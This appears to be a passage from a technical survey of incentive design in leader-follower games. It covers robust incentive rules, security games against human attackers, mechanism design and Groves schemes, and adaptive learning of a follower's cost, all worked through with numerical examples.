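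Errors affect the threat quite differently. Complying costs the follower 25 whatever the value of $t$, because the term with $t$ vanishes when the leader plays 0. The cheapest deviation costs it $36 - 9t^2$, which stays above 25 until $t$ reaches about 1.1, so the threat works perfectly up to that point and fails completely beyond it. A threat of 12 would hold up to $t = 1.8$, but the leader would have to play 12, at a cost of 144, after even the smallest accidental slip by the follower. Under the affine rule, such a slip costs the leader almost nothing.

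### Flattening the follower's response

In 1983 Cansever and Basar proposed a systematic way to use any spare freedom in the rule to reduce the harm from errors in $J_F$. As Groot and colleagues describe the method, the leader assumes nominal values for the parameters it does not know. It then looks for a smooth rule that is optimal for those values and makes the follower's response least sensitive to changes in the parameters.

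Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2012), in *A Full Characterization of the Set of Optimal Affine Solutions*, derived every affine rule that reaches a given target. If the follower's cost is smooth, a leader with m decision variables and a follower with n leave the rule with (m − 1)n free parameters.

Suppose the leader in the worked example can also charge the follower an amount $v$, which adds to the follower's cost. It could leave $u_L$ at 0 and announce $v = -10(u_F - 5)$, a charge of 10 for each unit below 5 and a payment of 10 for each unit above. The follower's cost becomes $(u_F - 5)^2 + 25$, which doesn't depend on the unknown $t$, so the follower always plays 5. Combining the two instruments, however, can leave the follower further from the target than the original rule does. With $u_L = u_F - 5$ and $v = -5(u_F - 5)$, the follower still plays 5 at $t = 1$, but plays 7.5 at $t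 = 1.5$.

If the leader has only $u_L$, it can still bend the rule, and Cansever and Basar allowed for such nonlinear terms. Take

$$u_L = 2(u_F - 5) - (u_F - 5)^2.$$

This rule has the same slope at the target, so the follower still plays 5 when $t = 1$. Near $t = 1$, the follower's action rises by 0.625 for each unit of $t$ instead of 1.67. At $t = 1.5$ the leader's cost is 0.33 instead of 7.8, and at $t = 1.8$ it is 0.64 instead of 41. The leader achieves this by reacting more strongly to shortfalls. If the follower plays 0, the rule requires the leader to play −35, at a cost of 1,250, and few followers would believe the leader would do that.

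Cansever and Basar extended the method to random systems in 1985 and found that the leader can sometimes make the follower's response completely insensitive to the unknown parameters. To do this, the leader must have all of the follower's information and observe the follower's action. Groot and colleagues object that the 1983 work did not analyse how well the leader does when its nominal values are wrong. The objection seems right to me in substance, since a derivative at the nominal value gives only the initial rate at which the follower's response changes.

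 It does not show how much a large error costs, and the leader's loss also includes the cost of its own reaction.

### Designing for the worst case

A leader that knows a range for $t$ can instead minimise its largest cost over that range. Suppose $t$ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and the leader considers only straight lines through its target. The best slope is then about 1.67 instead of 2. This lowers the leader's largest cost from 7.8 to 3.7, but raises its cost at $t = 1$ from zero to 0.57. The curved rule keeps the cost at or below 0.58 over the range and at zero when $t = 1$, provided the follower believes the leader would carry out the heavier reactions.

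The robust incentives of Xiang and Shi guard against a different unknown, a disturbance $v$ in the leader's own dynamics. For a chosen level $\gamma$, the leader looks for a policy that satisfies

$$\frac{J_L}{\mathbb{E}\int_0^T |v(t)|^2\,dt} \le \gamma^2$$

for every nonzero disturbance, with suitable weights on $v$. The leader's cost can then grow only in proportion to the energy of the disturbance. This guarantee does not cover mistakes about the follower's cost.

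*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) deals with all three kinds of error at once. A Markov decision process is a model of step-by-step planning in which each action leads to a new state with known probabilities and earns a reward. The leader has a budget of extra reward to place at certain states and benefits when the follower visits them. Both players now maximise payoffs instead of minimising costs.

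In one example, the follower can walk to a goal worth 3 or to a goal worth 2, and the leader can place up to 1 unit of reward on the way to the second. If the leader places the full unit, both routes are worth 3, and it has no budget left to break the tie. The leader's payoff is 1 if the follower chooses the second goal and 0 otherwise. With a budget of 1.2, the leader could make the second route worth 3.2, and the follower would still take it if it undervalued the reward by less than 0.2.

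Wu and colleagues call such a choice an interior-point allocation and compute the one with the largest margin. Ties cannot hurt the leader under this allocation, nor can errors in the follower's perception of the reward that are smaller than the margin. For a follower that plans imperfectly, they prove that the leader's payoff is at least

$$\left(1 - \frac{2\tau \log |A|}{b(1-\beta)}\right) v^*,$$

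where $v^*$ is the payoff with a rational follower, $\tau$ the degree of irrationality, $|A|$ the number of actions, $\beta$ the discount factor, and $b$ the follower's loss from switching to its next-best deterministic plan. The bound says nothing once $\tau$ is large enough to make the bracket negative. An interior-point allocation exists exactly when the leader can reach its best payoff without spending the whole budget.

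They tested the method on simulated cyberattacks, in which a defender places decoys to lure an attacker away from real targets. On a 6-by-6 grid, the standard and robust allocations both had a predicted payoff of 0.433 for the defender. Against a slightly irrational attacker ($\tau = 0.001$), the robust allocation still earned 0.433, while the standard one earned 0.324. If the attacker could pick any plan within 0.001 of its best, the guaranteed payoff was 0.379 for the robust allocation and 0.107 for the standard one. On a 10-by-10 grid, the two allocations did almost equally well against such attackers. Against a less rational attacker ($\tau = 0.1$), both were nearly worthless on the smaller grid.

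The robust allocation gave up no payoff against a rational attacker in these tests, but it used more of the budget. In a third test, on a computer network, it used all 4 units, while the standard allocation used 1.2. The model assigns no value to unspent budget, but a real defender would.

### A follower that only roughly optimises

There are two common ways to model a follower that makes mistakes. A near-optimal follower may choose any response whose cost is within some amount $\delta$ of the lowest, and the leader prepares for the worst of these. Under quantal response, the follower chooses at random but makes expensive mistakes less often. It picks action $i$ with probability

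$$q_i = \frac{e^{\lambda U_i}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k}},$$

where $U_i$ is its expected payoff from action $i$, or minus its expected cost. At $\lambda = 0$ it chooses blindly, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches a perfect optimiser.

The near-optimal and quantal models of the follower can rank the same rules in opposite orders. In the worked example with $t = 1$, a near-optimal follower with $\delta = 1$ complies exactly under the threat of 6, because any deviation would cost it at least 2 more. Under the affine rule, the same follower may deviate enough to cost the leader 1.67. A quantal follower with $\lambda = 1$ almost never chooses exactly 5, so the leader's average cost is 40.5 under the threat and 0.83 under the affine rule. Before choosing a rule, the leader needs to know whether the follower is careless about its costs or imprecise in its actions.

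Security games show how much a leader can lose by misjudging a follower that has only a few options. A defender with too few guards commits to random patrols, and an attacker learns the probabilities before choosing a target. Suppose there is one guard for two targets, A and B. If the attacker chooses an unguarded target, it gains 2 at A or 1 at B, and the defender loses 10 at A or 1 at B. An attack on a guarded target leaves both with 0. If the defender guards A with probability $p$, the attacker expects $2(1-p)$ from attacking A and $p$ from attacking B. These are equal at $p = 2/3$.

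| What the defender prepares for | Chance of guarding A | Loss, rational attacker that breaks ties for the defender | Worst loss, attacker within 0.3 of its best | Average loss, quantal attacker with $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable ties | 0.67 | 0.67 | 3.33 | 2.00 |
| Near-optimal responses | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.05 |
| Quantal response | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Any attack at all | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

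The second row is an example of a robust Stackelberg equilibrium. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) defines this as the leader's best commitment when the follower picks the response that is worst for the leader among those less than $\delta$ from the follower's optimum. The definition excludes responses exactly $\delta$ from the optimum because including them would leave some games with no best commitment.

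How much the leader gives up for this protection depends on what Gan and colleagues call the inducibility gap, $\Delta$. For each of the follower's actions, there is a largest margin by which the leader can make it better for the follower than all the others. The gap is the smallest of these margins. Here the defender can make B better than A by 1, by always guarding A, and can make A better than B by 2, so $\Delta = 1$. To protect itself against errors of up to $\delta = 0.3$, the defender mixes its ordinary commitment, with weight $1 - \delta/\Delta = 0.7$, and the commitment that makes B most attractive, with weight 0.3. It therefore guards A with probability $0.7 \times 2/3 + 0.3 \times 1 \approx 0.77$.

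The same construction works in any game with $\delta < \Delta$. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the leader loses at most $\delta/\Delta$ compared with the ordinary solution under favourable ties. The leader has also prepared for a rational follower's best response, so the same bound limits how much the leader loses by playing robustly against a rational follower. The bound can be very loose. In the example, it allows an extra loss of 3, but the actual extra loss is 0.1. When $\delta$ is above $\Delta$, the leader's payoff can drop abruptly. Gan and colleagues also proved that even closely approximating the best robust commitment is NP-hard, though the computation is manageable when the follower has few actions.

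Assuming that followers break ties in the leader's favour is even riskier when there are several of them. A single indifferent follower loses nothing by choosing the action the leader prefers. But as *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) points out, the leader's best equilibrium may leave all the followers worse off than another outcome would, and then the leader should not expect them to play it.

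### People as attackers

In August 2007, a system based on security games began scheduling security staff at Los Angeles International Airport, using software that assumed a perfectly rational attacker. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) tested that assumption on people in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*. Players chose one of eight doors to attack, three of which were guarded. They knew all the rewards and penalties, and before choosing they had either seen the guards' positions 0, 5 or 20 times or knew the exact probabilities. The main experiment had 178 engineering students, with 40 playing each setting, and every point won or lost was worth 15 cents.

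The robust strategy allowed for attacks on any door within 2.5 points of the best, usually three or four of the eight. It also assumed that people's estimates are biased towards all doors being equally well guarded. One version still assumed this bias even though players were shown the exact probability that each door was guarded. In one of the four payoff structures, it earned the defender an average of −0.33 points per game, compared with −2.19 for the strategy designed for a rational attacker.

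In the third payoff structure, where unexpected attacks did the defender less harm, the strategy for a rational attacker did significantly better than all the others, including the robust strategy, when players knew the probabilities. Pita and colleagues later found settings that made the robust strategy do better than the rational-attacker strategy, but a defender has to choose the settings before the attack.

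Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, ran a similar game online with eight gates and three guards. They fitted quantal response to earlier players' choices and got $\lambda = 0.55$. At that value, a person choosing between two gates that differ by one point picks the better one only about 63% of the time. They compared ten defender strategies in each of seven payoff structures, with 80 to 91 players per game. The strategies based on quantal response did significantly better than the strategy designed for a rational attacker in six of the seven structures, and better than Pita and colleagues' robust strategy in five. In all seven, they also beat the strategy that prepares for any attack.

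The robust strategy did worse because it left targets outside its range of plausible mistakes almost unguarded. One gate had a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10 for attackers, so the strategy guarded it at most 5% of the time. About 10% of players attacked it anyway, and the defender lost 6 points each time they succeeded. Quantal response gives every target some chance of attack, but in two further payoff structures it gave too little weight to the least guarded gate. More than 10% of players attacked that gate, and a version of the model that gave it extra weight did significantly better.

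All these players faced each patrol without learning from earlier attacks. According to *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games*, existing models of behaviour overlook how attackers in repeated games adapt after a success or a failure. A defender that keeps using a model fitted to early attacks may therefore misjudge later ones.

How much a defender should guard against imperfect attackers depends on how often it expects to meet them. In the game with two targets, preparing for quantal response raises the loss against a rational attacker from 0.67 to 0.86 but cuts the loss against a quantal attacker from 2.00 to 0.89. This preparation lowers the defender's expected loss if more than about one attacker in seven is quantal.

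## What changes when the follower's objective is private?

In the previous section, the leader misjudged the follower by accident. When only the follower knows its cost function, it can also mislead the leader deliberately, and it often gains by doing so.

Suppose the leader in the worked example knows that the follower's cost is $u_L^2 + u_F^2 - t\,u_L u_F$, but not whether $t$ is 1 or 1.5. The affine rule that makes the follower play 5 has slope $2/t$, which is 2 if $t = 1$ and 4/3 if $t = 1.5$. The leader asks the follower for $t$ and promises to use the matching slope.

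| True $t$ | Claimed $t$ | Slope | Follower plays | Follower's cost | Leader's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4/3 | 3.85 | 23.1 | 3.7 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 4/3 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 6.25 | 21.9 | 7.8 |

The follower lies in both cases. Any line through the target other than the tangent lets the follower reach a cost below 25, so it prefers every wrong slope to the right one. The leader can't fix this by assuming that each answer is a lie and swapping the slopes, because the follower chooses its answer to get the slope it prefers and would swap its answers too.

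Asking the follower does work if it has no stake in how the leader uses the answer. *Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation* makes this point about a firm that divides a resource among its divisions. If the managers don't care who gets what, headquarters can ask them how productive the resource would be.

The leader could also make the follower play 5 whatever $t$ is, either with the previous section's charge of 10 for each unit below 5 or with a heavy enough threat. But both schemes leave the follower with a cost of 25, and a follower with the right to refuse them would do so.

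### Mechanisms and honest reports

Economists call a private fact such as $t$ the follower's type, and they call the study of these problems mechanism design. A mechanism is a rule that maps what the participants report or do to outcomes and payments, and its designer has to choose it without knowing their types. Leonid Hurwicz introduced the idea in 1960 and shared the 2007 economics prize with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, who developed it. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007*, earlier economists had mostly asked when markets allocate resources well, and Hurwicz's definition let economists compare markets with every other possible set of rules.

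In the leader-follower setting, a mechanism can be a menu of contracts, one for each type. The contract for type $s$ specifies both actions and a payment $p(s)$ to the follower. If a follower of type $t$ takes it, the follower's net cost is

$$C(s;t) = J_F\big(u_L(s), u_F(s); t\big) - p(s).$$

The menu has to satisfy two conditions for every $t$ and $s$:

$$C(t;t) \le C(s;t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad C(t;t) \le \bar C,$$

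where $\bar C$ is the follower's cost if it refuses. The first condition is incentive compatibility, which means that no type prefers another type's contract. The second is the participation constraint. Ratliff, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *A Perspective on Incentive Design*, point out that $m$ types give $m(m-1)$ incentive-compatibility conditions. If higher types always value an increase in the action more, the designer needs only $2(m-1)$ of them, which for ten types means 18 instead of 90.

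The revelation principle implies that a designer can do no better with a more elaborate mechanism, such as several rounds of bargaining, than with a menu. Suppose an elaborate mechanism leads type 1 to send one message and type 1.5 to send another. The designer can replace it with a mechanism that asks the follower for its type and then sends the message that type would have sent. A follower that claims the wrong type triggers the other type's message. It could have sent that message in the original mechanism and preferred not to, so it has no reason to lie.

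The revelation principle lets the designer search only among mechanisms in which honesty is in each follower's interest, because these can produce any outcome that another mechanism can. Allan Gibbard published the first version in 1973, and by 1979 several economists had extended it to participants who are unsure of one another's types. The principle doesn't imply that followers are honest in practice, or guarantee that honesty is the only equilibrium. With several followers there may be worse equilibria, as there were for the affine rule with two followers. Maskin gave the first general solution to that problem in 1977.

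### A contract for two types

Suppose money counts equally in both players' costs, and a follower that refuses has cost 0 and leaves the leader with a cost of 25. If the leader knows $t$, it pays the follower exactly $J_F$, so it chooses the actions that minimise $J_L + J_F$. For $t = 1$ these are $u_L = 2/3$ and $u_F = 8/3$. The leader pays 5.8 and its total cost is 11.7, compared with the 12.5 it incurred earlier by paying for $u_F = 2.5$ and keeping $u_L = 0$. A follower with $t = 1.5$ is cheaper to hire because it benefits more when the two actions move together, and the leader's total cost is 10.5.

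Now suppose the leader doesn't know $t$ and offers both contracts. The type 1.5 follower takes the one meant for type 1, which pays 5.78 for actions that cost this follower only 4.89. It makes a profit of 0.89, whereas its own contract would give it none. To get the follower to choose its own contract, the leader has to offer it the same profit there. Economists call this profit an information rent.

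The leader can reduce the rent by making type 1's contract less attractive to type 1.5. The rent is $\tfrac12 u_L u_F$, where $u_L$ and $u_F$ are the leader's and follower's actions in type 1's contract, so it shrinks if the leader lowers $u_L$. If the two types are equally likely, the best menu is as follows.

| | $u_L$ | $u_F$ | Payment | Follower's profit | Leader's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
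| $t = 1$, known | 0.67 | 2.67 | 5.78 | 0 | 11.67 |
| $t = 1.5$, known | 1.09 | 2.91 | 4.89 | 0 | 10.45 |
| $t = 1$, private | 0.32 | 2.54 | 5.74 | 0 | 11.90 |
| $t = 1.5$, private | 1.09 | 2.91 | 5.30 | 0.40 | 10.86 |

The leader's average cost rises from 11.06 to 11.38. It would have risen to 11.51 if the leader had paid the full rent of 0.89 and left type 1's actions unchanged. Only type 1's actions change, while type 1.5 acts as it would if the leader knew its type. If the probability of type 1 is a third or less, the leader sets $u_L = 0$ in type 1's contract and pays 6.25 for $u_F = 2.5$. The cost of that contract then doesn't depend on $t$, so the rent disappears.

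This menu also has a credibility problem. Once the follower has picked type 1's contract, the leader knows that $t = 1$, and the two could together save 0.23 by switching to $(2/3, 8/3)$. But if a follower with $t = 1.5$ expected the switch, it would pick type 1's contract too. The leader therefore has to refuse the switch, even though both players would want it.

Checking the follower's claim afterwards also reduces the rent. *Distributionally Robust Auction Design with Deferred Inspection* (Bayrak and Bichler, 2025) describes a seller who knows only that a buyer's value for an item is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best fixed price earns 0.25 on average. If the seller can observe the true value later for free, it can instead hold the buyer's bid as a deposit and give higher bids a better chance of winning. By returning part of the deposit only if the bid was honest,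 the seller can earn about 0.38. A seller who knew the value from the start could earn 0.5, so the later check recovers about half of the revenue lost to the buyer's private information.

### Hidden types and hidden actions

Laffont and Martimort (2001) argue in *The Theory of Incentives I* that delegation is a problem only if the follower has private information. Without it, they write, the leader could offer a contract that "perfectly controls the agent", much as the affine rule does. They distinguish hidden knowledge, such as an unknown $t$, from hidden action, where the leader can't see what the follower does. The leader in the two-type contract saw $u_F$ perfectly and was ignorant only of $t$. In a pure hidden-action problem, the leader knows the follower's costs but sees only a result that depends on both the follower's action and chance.

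Suppose a project is worth 10 if it succeeds. It succeeds 50% of the time if the follower makes no effort and 80% of the time if the follower does, and effort costs the follower 1. In the simplest solution, which Carroll (2021) describes in *Contract Theory* as "selling the firm to the agent", the follower pays the leader 7 in advance and keeps whatever the project earns. On average, the follower breaks even with effort and loses 2 without it, so it makes the effort. The leader collects the entire surplus of 7 without observing anything.

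But if the project fails, the follower loses the 7 it paid as well as its effort. It may dislike the risk or not have the money. If the leader can pay the follower but not charge it, the leader must offer a bonus of at least $1/0.3 \approx 3.33$ for success, since effort costs the follower 1 and raises the chance of success by 0.3. The expected bonus is 2.67, which leaves the leader with 5.33, barely more than the 5 it would get with no bonus and no effort. If effort cost 1.2 instead, the leader would keep only 4.8 and would do better to pay no bonus, although effort adds 3 to the expected value of the project.

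### Giving each division the whole firm's objective

Ho and colleagues used a firm with two divisions to show how a leader can get honest answers without knowing the types in advance. Headquarters divides resources between divisions A and B. The firm's profit is $J_A(u_A, \xi_A) + J_B(u_B, \xi_B)$, where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the allocations and only each division knows its own parameter $\xi$. Headquarters asks for the parameters, makes the allocation that would be best if the answers $\hat\xi_A$ and $\hat\xi_B$ were true, and pays division A a bonus of

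$$J_B(u_B, \hat\xi_B) - h_A(\hat\xi_B).$$

Division A now earns its own true profit plus B's reported profit, minus a term A can't influence. Headquarters maximises the sum of the two reported profits, so A does best by reporting the true $\xi_A$, even if it knows that B is lying.

Theodore Groves, who devised the scheme, proved in *Incentives in Teams* (1973) that these bonuses lead managers to send accurate information and make the decisions that are best for the firm. In *Incentives in a Divisionalized Firm*, Groves and Loeb (1979) judged each manager on the division's profit minus the reported harm that the manager's message does to the other divisions.

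The two subsystems in the second section share one unit of a resource and have costs $(z_i - 1)^2$. Subsystem 1 could get the whole unit there without paying by claiming to need two. Under the Groves and Loeb rule, it pays the cost that its presence imposes on subsystem 2. If it is honest, it gets half the unit and pays 0.25, for a total cost of 0.5. If it claims to need two units, its own cost is zero but it pays 1, so its total cost is 1. Understating also leaves it worse off than honesty. If it claims to need only half a unit, it gets a quarter, and its total cost is about 0.63.

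The payments don't balance, because the two subsystems pay the coordinator a total of 0.5 and it can't simply hand the money back. If it returned half to each, subsystem 1 could cut its cost after the refund from 0.25 to 0.17 by claiming to need 4/3 of a unit. Ho and colleagues note that headquarters can choose the terms $h_A$ and $h_B$ so that it always has enough money for the bonuses, but this is a weaker condition than payments that add up to zero.

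Sometimes the scheme needs money from outside. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of Erika, who might sell a piano to Peter when neither knows what it is worth to the other. The Groves scheme would charge Peter what Erika says it is worth to her, and pay Erika what Peter says it is worth to him. They would trade whenever the piano is worth more to Peter than to Erika, but somebody else would have to cover the difference between the two payments. Without that money, no mechanism can ensure every worthwhile trade if both are free to walk away. If both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best mechanism produces a trade only when Peter's value exceeds Erika's by at least 1/4, which loses about 16% of the possible gains.

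The scheme is also vulnerable to collusion, because Groves assumed that each manager acts alone. If both subsystems claim to need only half a unit, each still gets half, but neither appears to impose any cost on the other, so they pay nothing and each one's total cost falls from 0.5 to 0.25. They need some way to enforce the agreement, because either one could reduce its cost further, to 0.125, by secretly reporting its true need.

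Under ordinary profit sharing, honesty is a manager's best choice only if the other managers are honest too. A firm might still prefer profit sharing because it also gives every manager a stake in the whole firm and requires headquarters to know only the total profit. However, according to *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard*, when managers dislike effort, honesty is generally not an equilibrium under profit sharing, while a reinterpreted Groves scheme still works in a model without uncertainty.

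### Two ways to design an incentive

Ratliff and colleagues observe that control theorists handle systems that change over time, but often leave out constraints for participation and honest reporting, and usually assume the designer has reliable information that nobody can manipulate. Economists include these constraints but have mostly studied static problems.

| | Incentive strategies in control theory | Mechanism design |
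|---|---|---|
| What the leader knows | The follower's cost function | The possible types and their probabilities |
| What the leader observes | The follower's action, or enough to work it out | Reports or choices from a menu, and any results the contract depends on |
| Can the follower refuse? | Usually not | Usually yes |
| What the leader achieves | Its optimum, if it can punish enough | The best outcome in which every type takes part and honesty pays |
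| Leader's cost in the worked example | 0 | 11.4 on average |

Most of the difference in the last row comes from the follower's right to refuse, which alone raises the leader's average cost from 0 to 11.1 when the leader knows $t$. Keeping $t$ private adds only 0.3. In the single-item sale, by contrast, private information halves the seller's revenue. A designer should therefore find out which constraint hurts the leader more before spending money on learning the follower's type.

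### Contracts for a leader that knows very little

The two-type menu requires the leader to know which types are possible and how likely each is. A leader that meets the same follower repeatedly may be able to estimate the follower's type from its behaviour, but other leaders must design the menu without that estimate.

Optimal mechanisms can depend heavily on the designer's knowledge of the agents' beliefs. Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, describes a seller with two buyers who value an item identically half the time. The seller charges the higher bidder its full bid and makes each buyer accept a side bet, which pays the buyer 1 if the two bids match exactly and costs it 1 if they don't. The bet is fair for a buyer that bids honestly, but a buyer that bids below its value is certain to lose 1, which is more than it could save on the price. The seller therefore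 captures the full value of the item. But the scheme stops working if the buyers' beliefs about each other differ slightly from what the seller assumed, and Carroll doubts that anyone would use it.

Robust contract theory looks for the contract with the best guarantee instead. Suppose the leader knows one thing the follower can do, which is to produce 10 on average at a cost of 2.5, and nothing about its other options. It offers the follower half of the output. The follower can secure $5 - 2.5 = 2.5$ with the known action, so it will never choose anything that pays it less than 2.5 on average. Since it is paid half, average output must be at least 5, and the leader keeps at least 2.5. Carroll's general formula for the guarantee from a share $\alpha$ is

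$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,u_0(\alpha),$$

where $u_0(\alpha)$ is the most the follower can earn from the actions the leader knows about. Here the guarantee is highest at exactly one half. Carroll also proved that when the leader can't impose fines, no other form of contract guarantees more than the best fixed share. A bonus for the highest output alone can go badly wrong, because the follower may have a cheap way to reach that level sometimes and produce nothing the rest of the time.

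Leonid Hurwicz and Leonard Shapiro had found a similar result in 1978 for a follower whose effort has a quadratic cost with a coefficient unknown to the leader. If output equals effort $e$ and effort costs $ce^2$, a follower that keeps half the output chooses $e = 1/(4c)$, and the leader earns $1/(8c)$. A leader that knew $c$ could earn $1/(4c)$. Equal sharing therefore guarantees the leader half of that amount for any $c$, and no contract guarantees a larger fraction.

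Guarding against wrong beliefs leaves the leader worse off when those beliefs are right. Bayrak and Bichler compared a mechanism designed for uniformly distributed values with a robust one designed for the worst case. They tested both on mixtures of the uniform distribution and a worst-case distribution, and the robust mechanism did better once the worst-case distribution had a weight of about a third.

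In some dynamic problems the leader doesn't need to know the follower's cost at all. Matt, Bolognani and Dörfler (2026), in *Optimal Functional Incentives for Control*, study a leader that fixes a payment rule in advance and leaves the follower to run the system. The state follows $x_{k+1} = a x_k + b u_k$, where $u_k$ is the follower's effort, which costs it $r u_k^2$. The leader's cost is $q$ times the squared error $(x_k - x_{\text{ref}})^2$, plus a payment of $\theta\,(x_k - x_{\text{ref}})\,u_k$. The price of effort is thus proportional to the current error. Over a long horizon, the best rate is

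$$\theta = \frac{qb}{a-1},$$

which doesn't contain the follower's private cost $r$. A higher rate buys more effort but also raises the bill, and a change in $r$ scales both effects equally.

With $a = 0.4$, $b = q = 1$ and a reference of 1, the best rate is −1.67 whether $r$ is 1 or 4. The leader's long-run cost per step is 0.42 when $r = 1$ and 0.74 when $r = 4$, compared with 1 if it pays nothing. So $r$ affects the leader's cost but not the rate it should announce. The follower also keeps half of every payment as profit. The leader could recover this profit with a fixed charge if it knew $r$, but otherwise it can't tell how large a charge the follower would accept.

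Matt and colleagues derived the formula for systems with a single state and a single input. It fails if the follower's penalty on effort is so small that the follower would overreact and destabilise the system, which in this example happens when $r$ is below about 0.6. It also fails when $a = 1$, where the error eventually disappears and the best rate does depend on $r$. They also assume that the follower considers only the current step. A follower that looked further ahead would have a reason to hold back, because its effort shrinks the error and so lowers the price it is paid for future effort.

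## Can the leader learn the follower's objective while steering it?

A leader that meets the same follower many times can infer the follower's type from its behaviour instead of asking. In adaptive incentive design, the leader repeatedly posts an incentive, observes the response, and updates its estimate of the follower's cost function to choose a better incentive.

Suppose the leader in the worked example believes that $t = 1$ and posts the rule with slope 2, but the true value is 1.5. The follower plays 6.25. A follower with $t = 1$ would have played 5, and only $t = 1.5$ makes 6.25 the best response. The leader therefore changes the slope to 4/3, the follower plays 5, and the leader's cost falls from 7.8 to zero. One round is enough to learn $t$ because it is the only unknown, the leader sees the action exactly, and the follower considers only the current round.

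### Why probing conflicts with steering

With more unknowns, the leader has to try several incentives. Suppose the follower chooses $x$, its marginal cost is $\theta_0 + \theta_1 x$, and the leader charges $p$ per unit. The follower stops where $\theta_0 + \theta_1 x + p = 0$. If the true weights are $\theta_0 = -2$ and $\theta_1 = 2$, the follower chooses $x = 1$ when there is no charge. From this, the leader learns only that the two weights add up to zero. It needs to see how the follower responds to a different charge before it can work out that getting $x = 2$ requires a subsidy of 2 per unit.

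The distance between the responses matters when the data contain errors. Suppose each recorded charge may be wrong by up to 0.1. If the two responses are 0 and 1, the leader can place $\theta_1$ between 1.8 and 2.2. If they are 1 and 1.1, $\theta_1$ could be anything from 0 to 4. The leader therefore learns most by pushing the follower to widely different actions, most of which the leader does not want. When it steers, it repeats the incentive that looks best, so the responses cluster around one point.

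A method by Lillian Ratliff and Tanner Fiez relied on data that keep varying enough, a condition control engineers call "persistent excitation". In the later paper *Adaptive Incentive Design with Minimized Regret*, Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang describe this condition as hard to satisfy or to check in advance. They proposed that the leader probe only when its data are no longer informative enough, and worked this out for followers with quadratic costs.

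### An algorithm that switches between the two

*A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) extends the idea to several followers with more general costs. Each follower $i$ picks a number $x_i$ within fixed limits. The leader has a target action $x_i^\dagger$ and a target payment $u_i^\dagger$ for each follower, and it charges

$$u_i^\dagger + p_i\,(x_i - x_i^\dagger).$$

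Only the slopes $p_i$ remain to be chosen. With the right slopes, this affine charge never exceeds any other smooth convex charge that depends only on the follower's own action and achieves the same target, because a convex curve lies above its tangent.

The leader writes each follower's marginal cost as a sum of known features with unknown weights:

$$\frac{\partial \ell_i(x)}{\partial x_i} = \theta_i^{\mathsf T}\,\Phi(x).$$

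Here $\ell_i$ is the follower's cost before the charge, and $\Phi(x)$ lists all products of the followers' actions up to some degree. For three followers and degree two there are ten features (a constant, the three actions, and their six squares and products), so the leader has thirty weights to learn. If no follower is at one of its limits, equilibrium requires

$$\theta_i^{\mathsf T}\,\Phi(x) + p_i = 0.$$

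This equation is linear in the weights even when the costs are complicated. The leader uses ordinary least squares to choose the weights that minimize the sum of the squared left-hand sides. It discards any round in which a follower was at a limit, because that follower might have gone further without the limit.

To decide when to probe, the leader adds up the matrices $\Phi(x)\Phi(x)^{\mathsf T}$ from the rounds it has used and inverts the total. The trace of the inverse (the sum of its diagonal entries) stays large as long as the data say little about some combination of weights. In round $t$ the leader compares this trace with $1/(t^{\alpha}\log t)$, where it has fixed $\alpha$ between 1/2 and 1 beforehand. If the trace is larger, the leader probes. It draws the slopes at random from a normal distribution, observes the responses and updates the weights. Otherwise it steers, using its current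 estimates $\hat\theta_i$ to set

$$p_i = -\hat\theta_i^{\mathsf T}\,\Phi(x^\dagger),$$

and it leaves the estimates alone.

Vasileiou and colleagues measure performance by regret, the sum over rounds of the squared gap between the leader's cost and its minimum. They prove that, with probability one, the squared error in the weights shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-\alpha}$ and regret grows no faster than $t^{\alpha}\log t$. The average regret per round therefore goes to zero. Setting $\alpha = 1/2$ gives the best regret bound, while a larger $\alpha$ gives more accurate estimates but requires more probing. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the share of rounds spent probing falls by a factor of about seven between round 10,000 and round 1,000,000. But a guarantee about the long-run average gives little assurance about the first probes, so a leader that cannot tolerate even one very bad response should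 not draw its incentives at random.

In the basic version, the leader sees the followers' actions exactly, and the only errors are in the estimator's record of the incentives, as could happen if a separate statistical agency did the estimating. Estimation is harder when the followers respond to a disturbed version of the incentive, because their actions then depend on the disturbance, and least squares stays biased however many rounds the leader observes. Vasileiou and colleagues solve this by posting each probe three times. The estimator combines the first two responses, whose disturbances are independent, and uses the third to check whether the followers are safely away from their limits. The rates stay the same if the disturbances are bounded and the followers have enough room to move.

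In simulations with three followers, ten runs of each version matched the predicted rates. When two followers had trigonometric costs that the leader's polynomial features could only approximate, the error in the leader's incentive levelled off above zero.

The theory also assumes that costs curve enough to give exactly one equilibrium for every incentive, and that followers cannot refuse the scheme. Its strongest assumption is that in every round, the followers reach the equilibrium of that round's game before the leader observes their responses, and none of them considers what its response will reveal to the leader.

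### Steering without estimating preferences

Some followers need time to reach equilibrium. Ratliff and colleagues point out that the users of a service may still be learning their own preferences. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (2024) describes a scheme that works with any learning rule the followers use, provided certain convergence conditions hold. The scheme bases each follower's charge on that follower's externality, the harm its current action does to everyone else.

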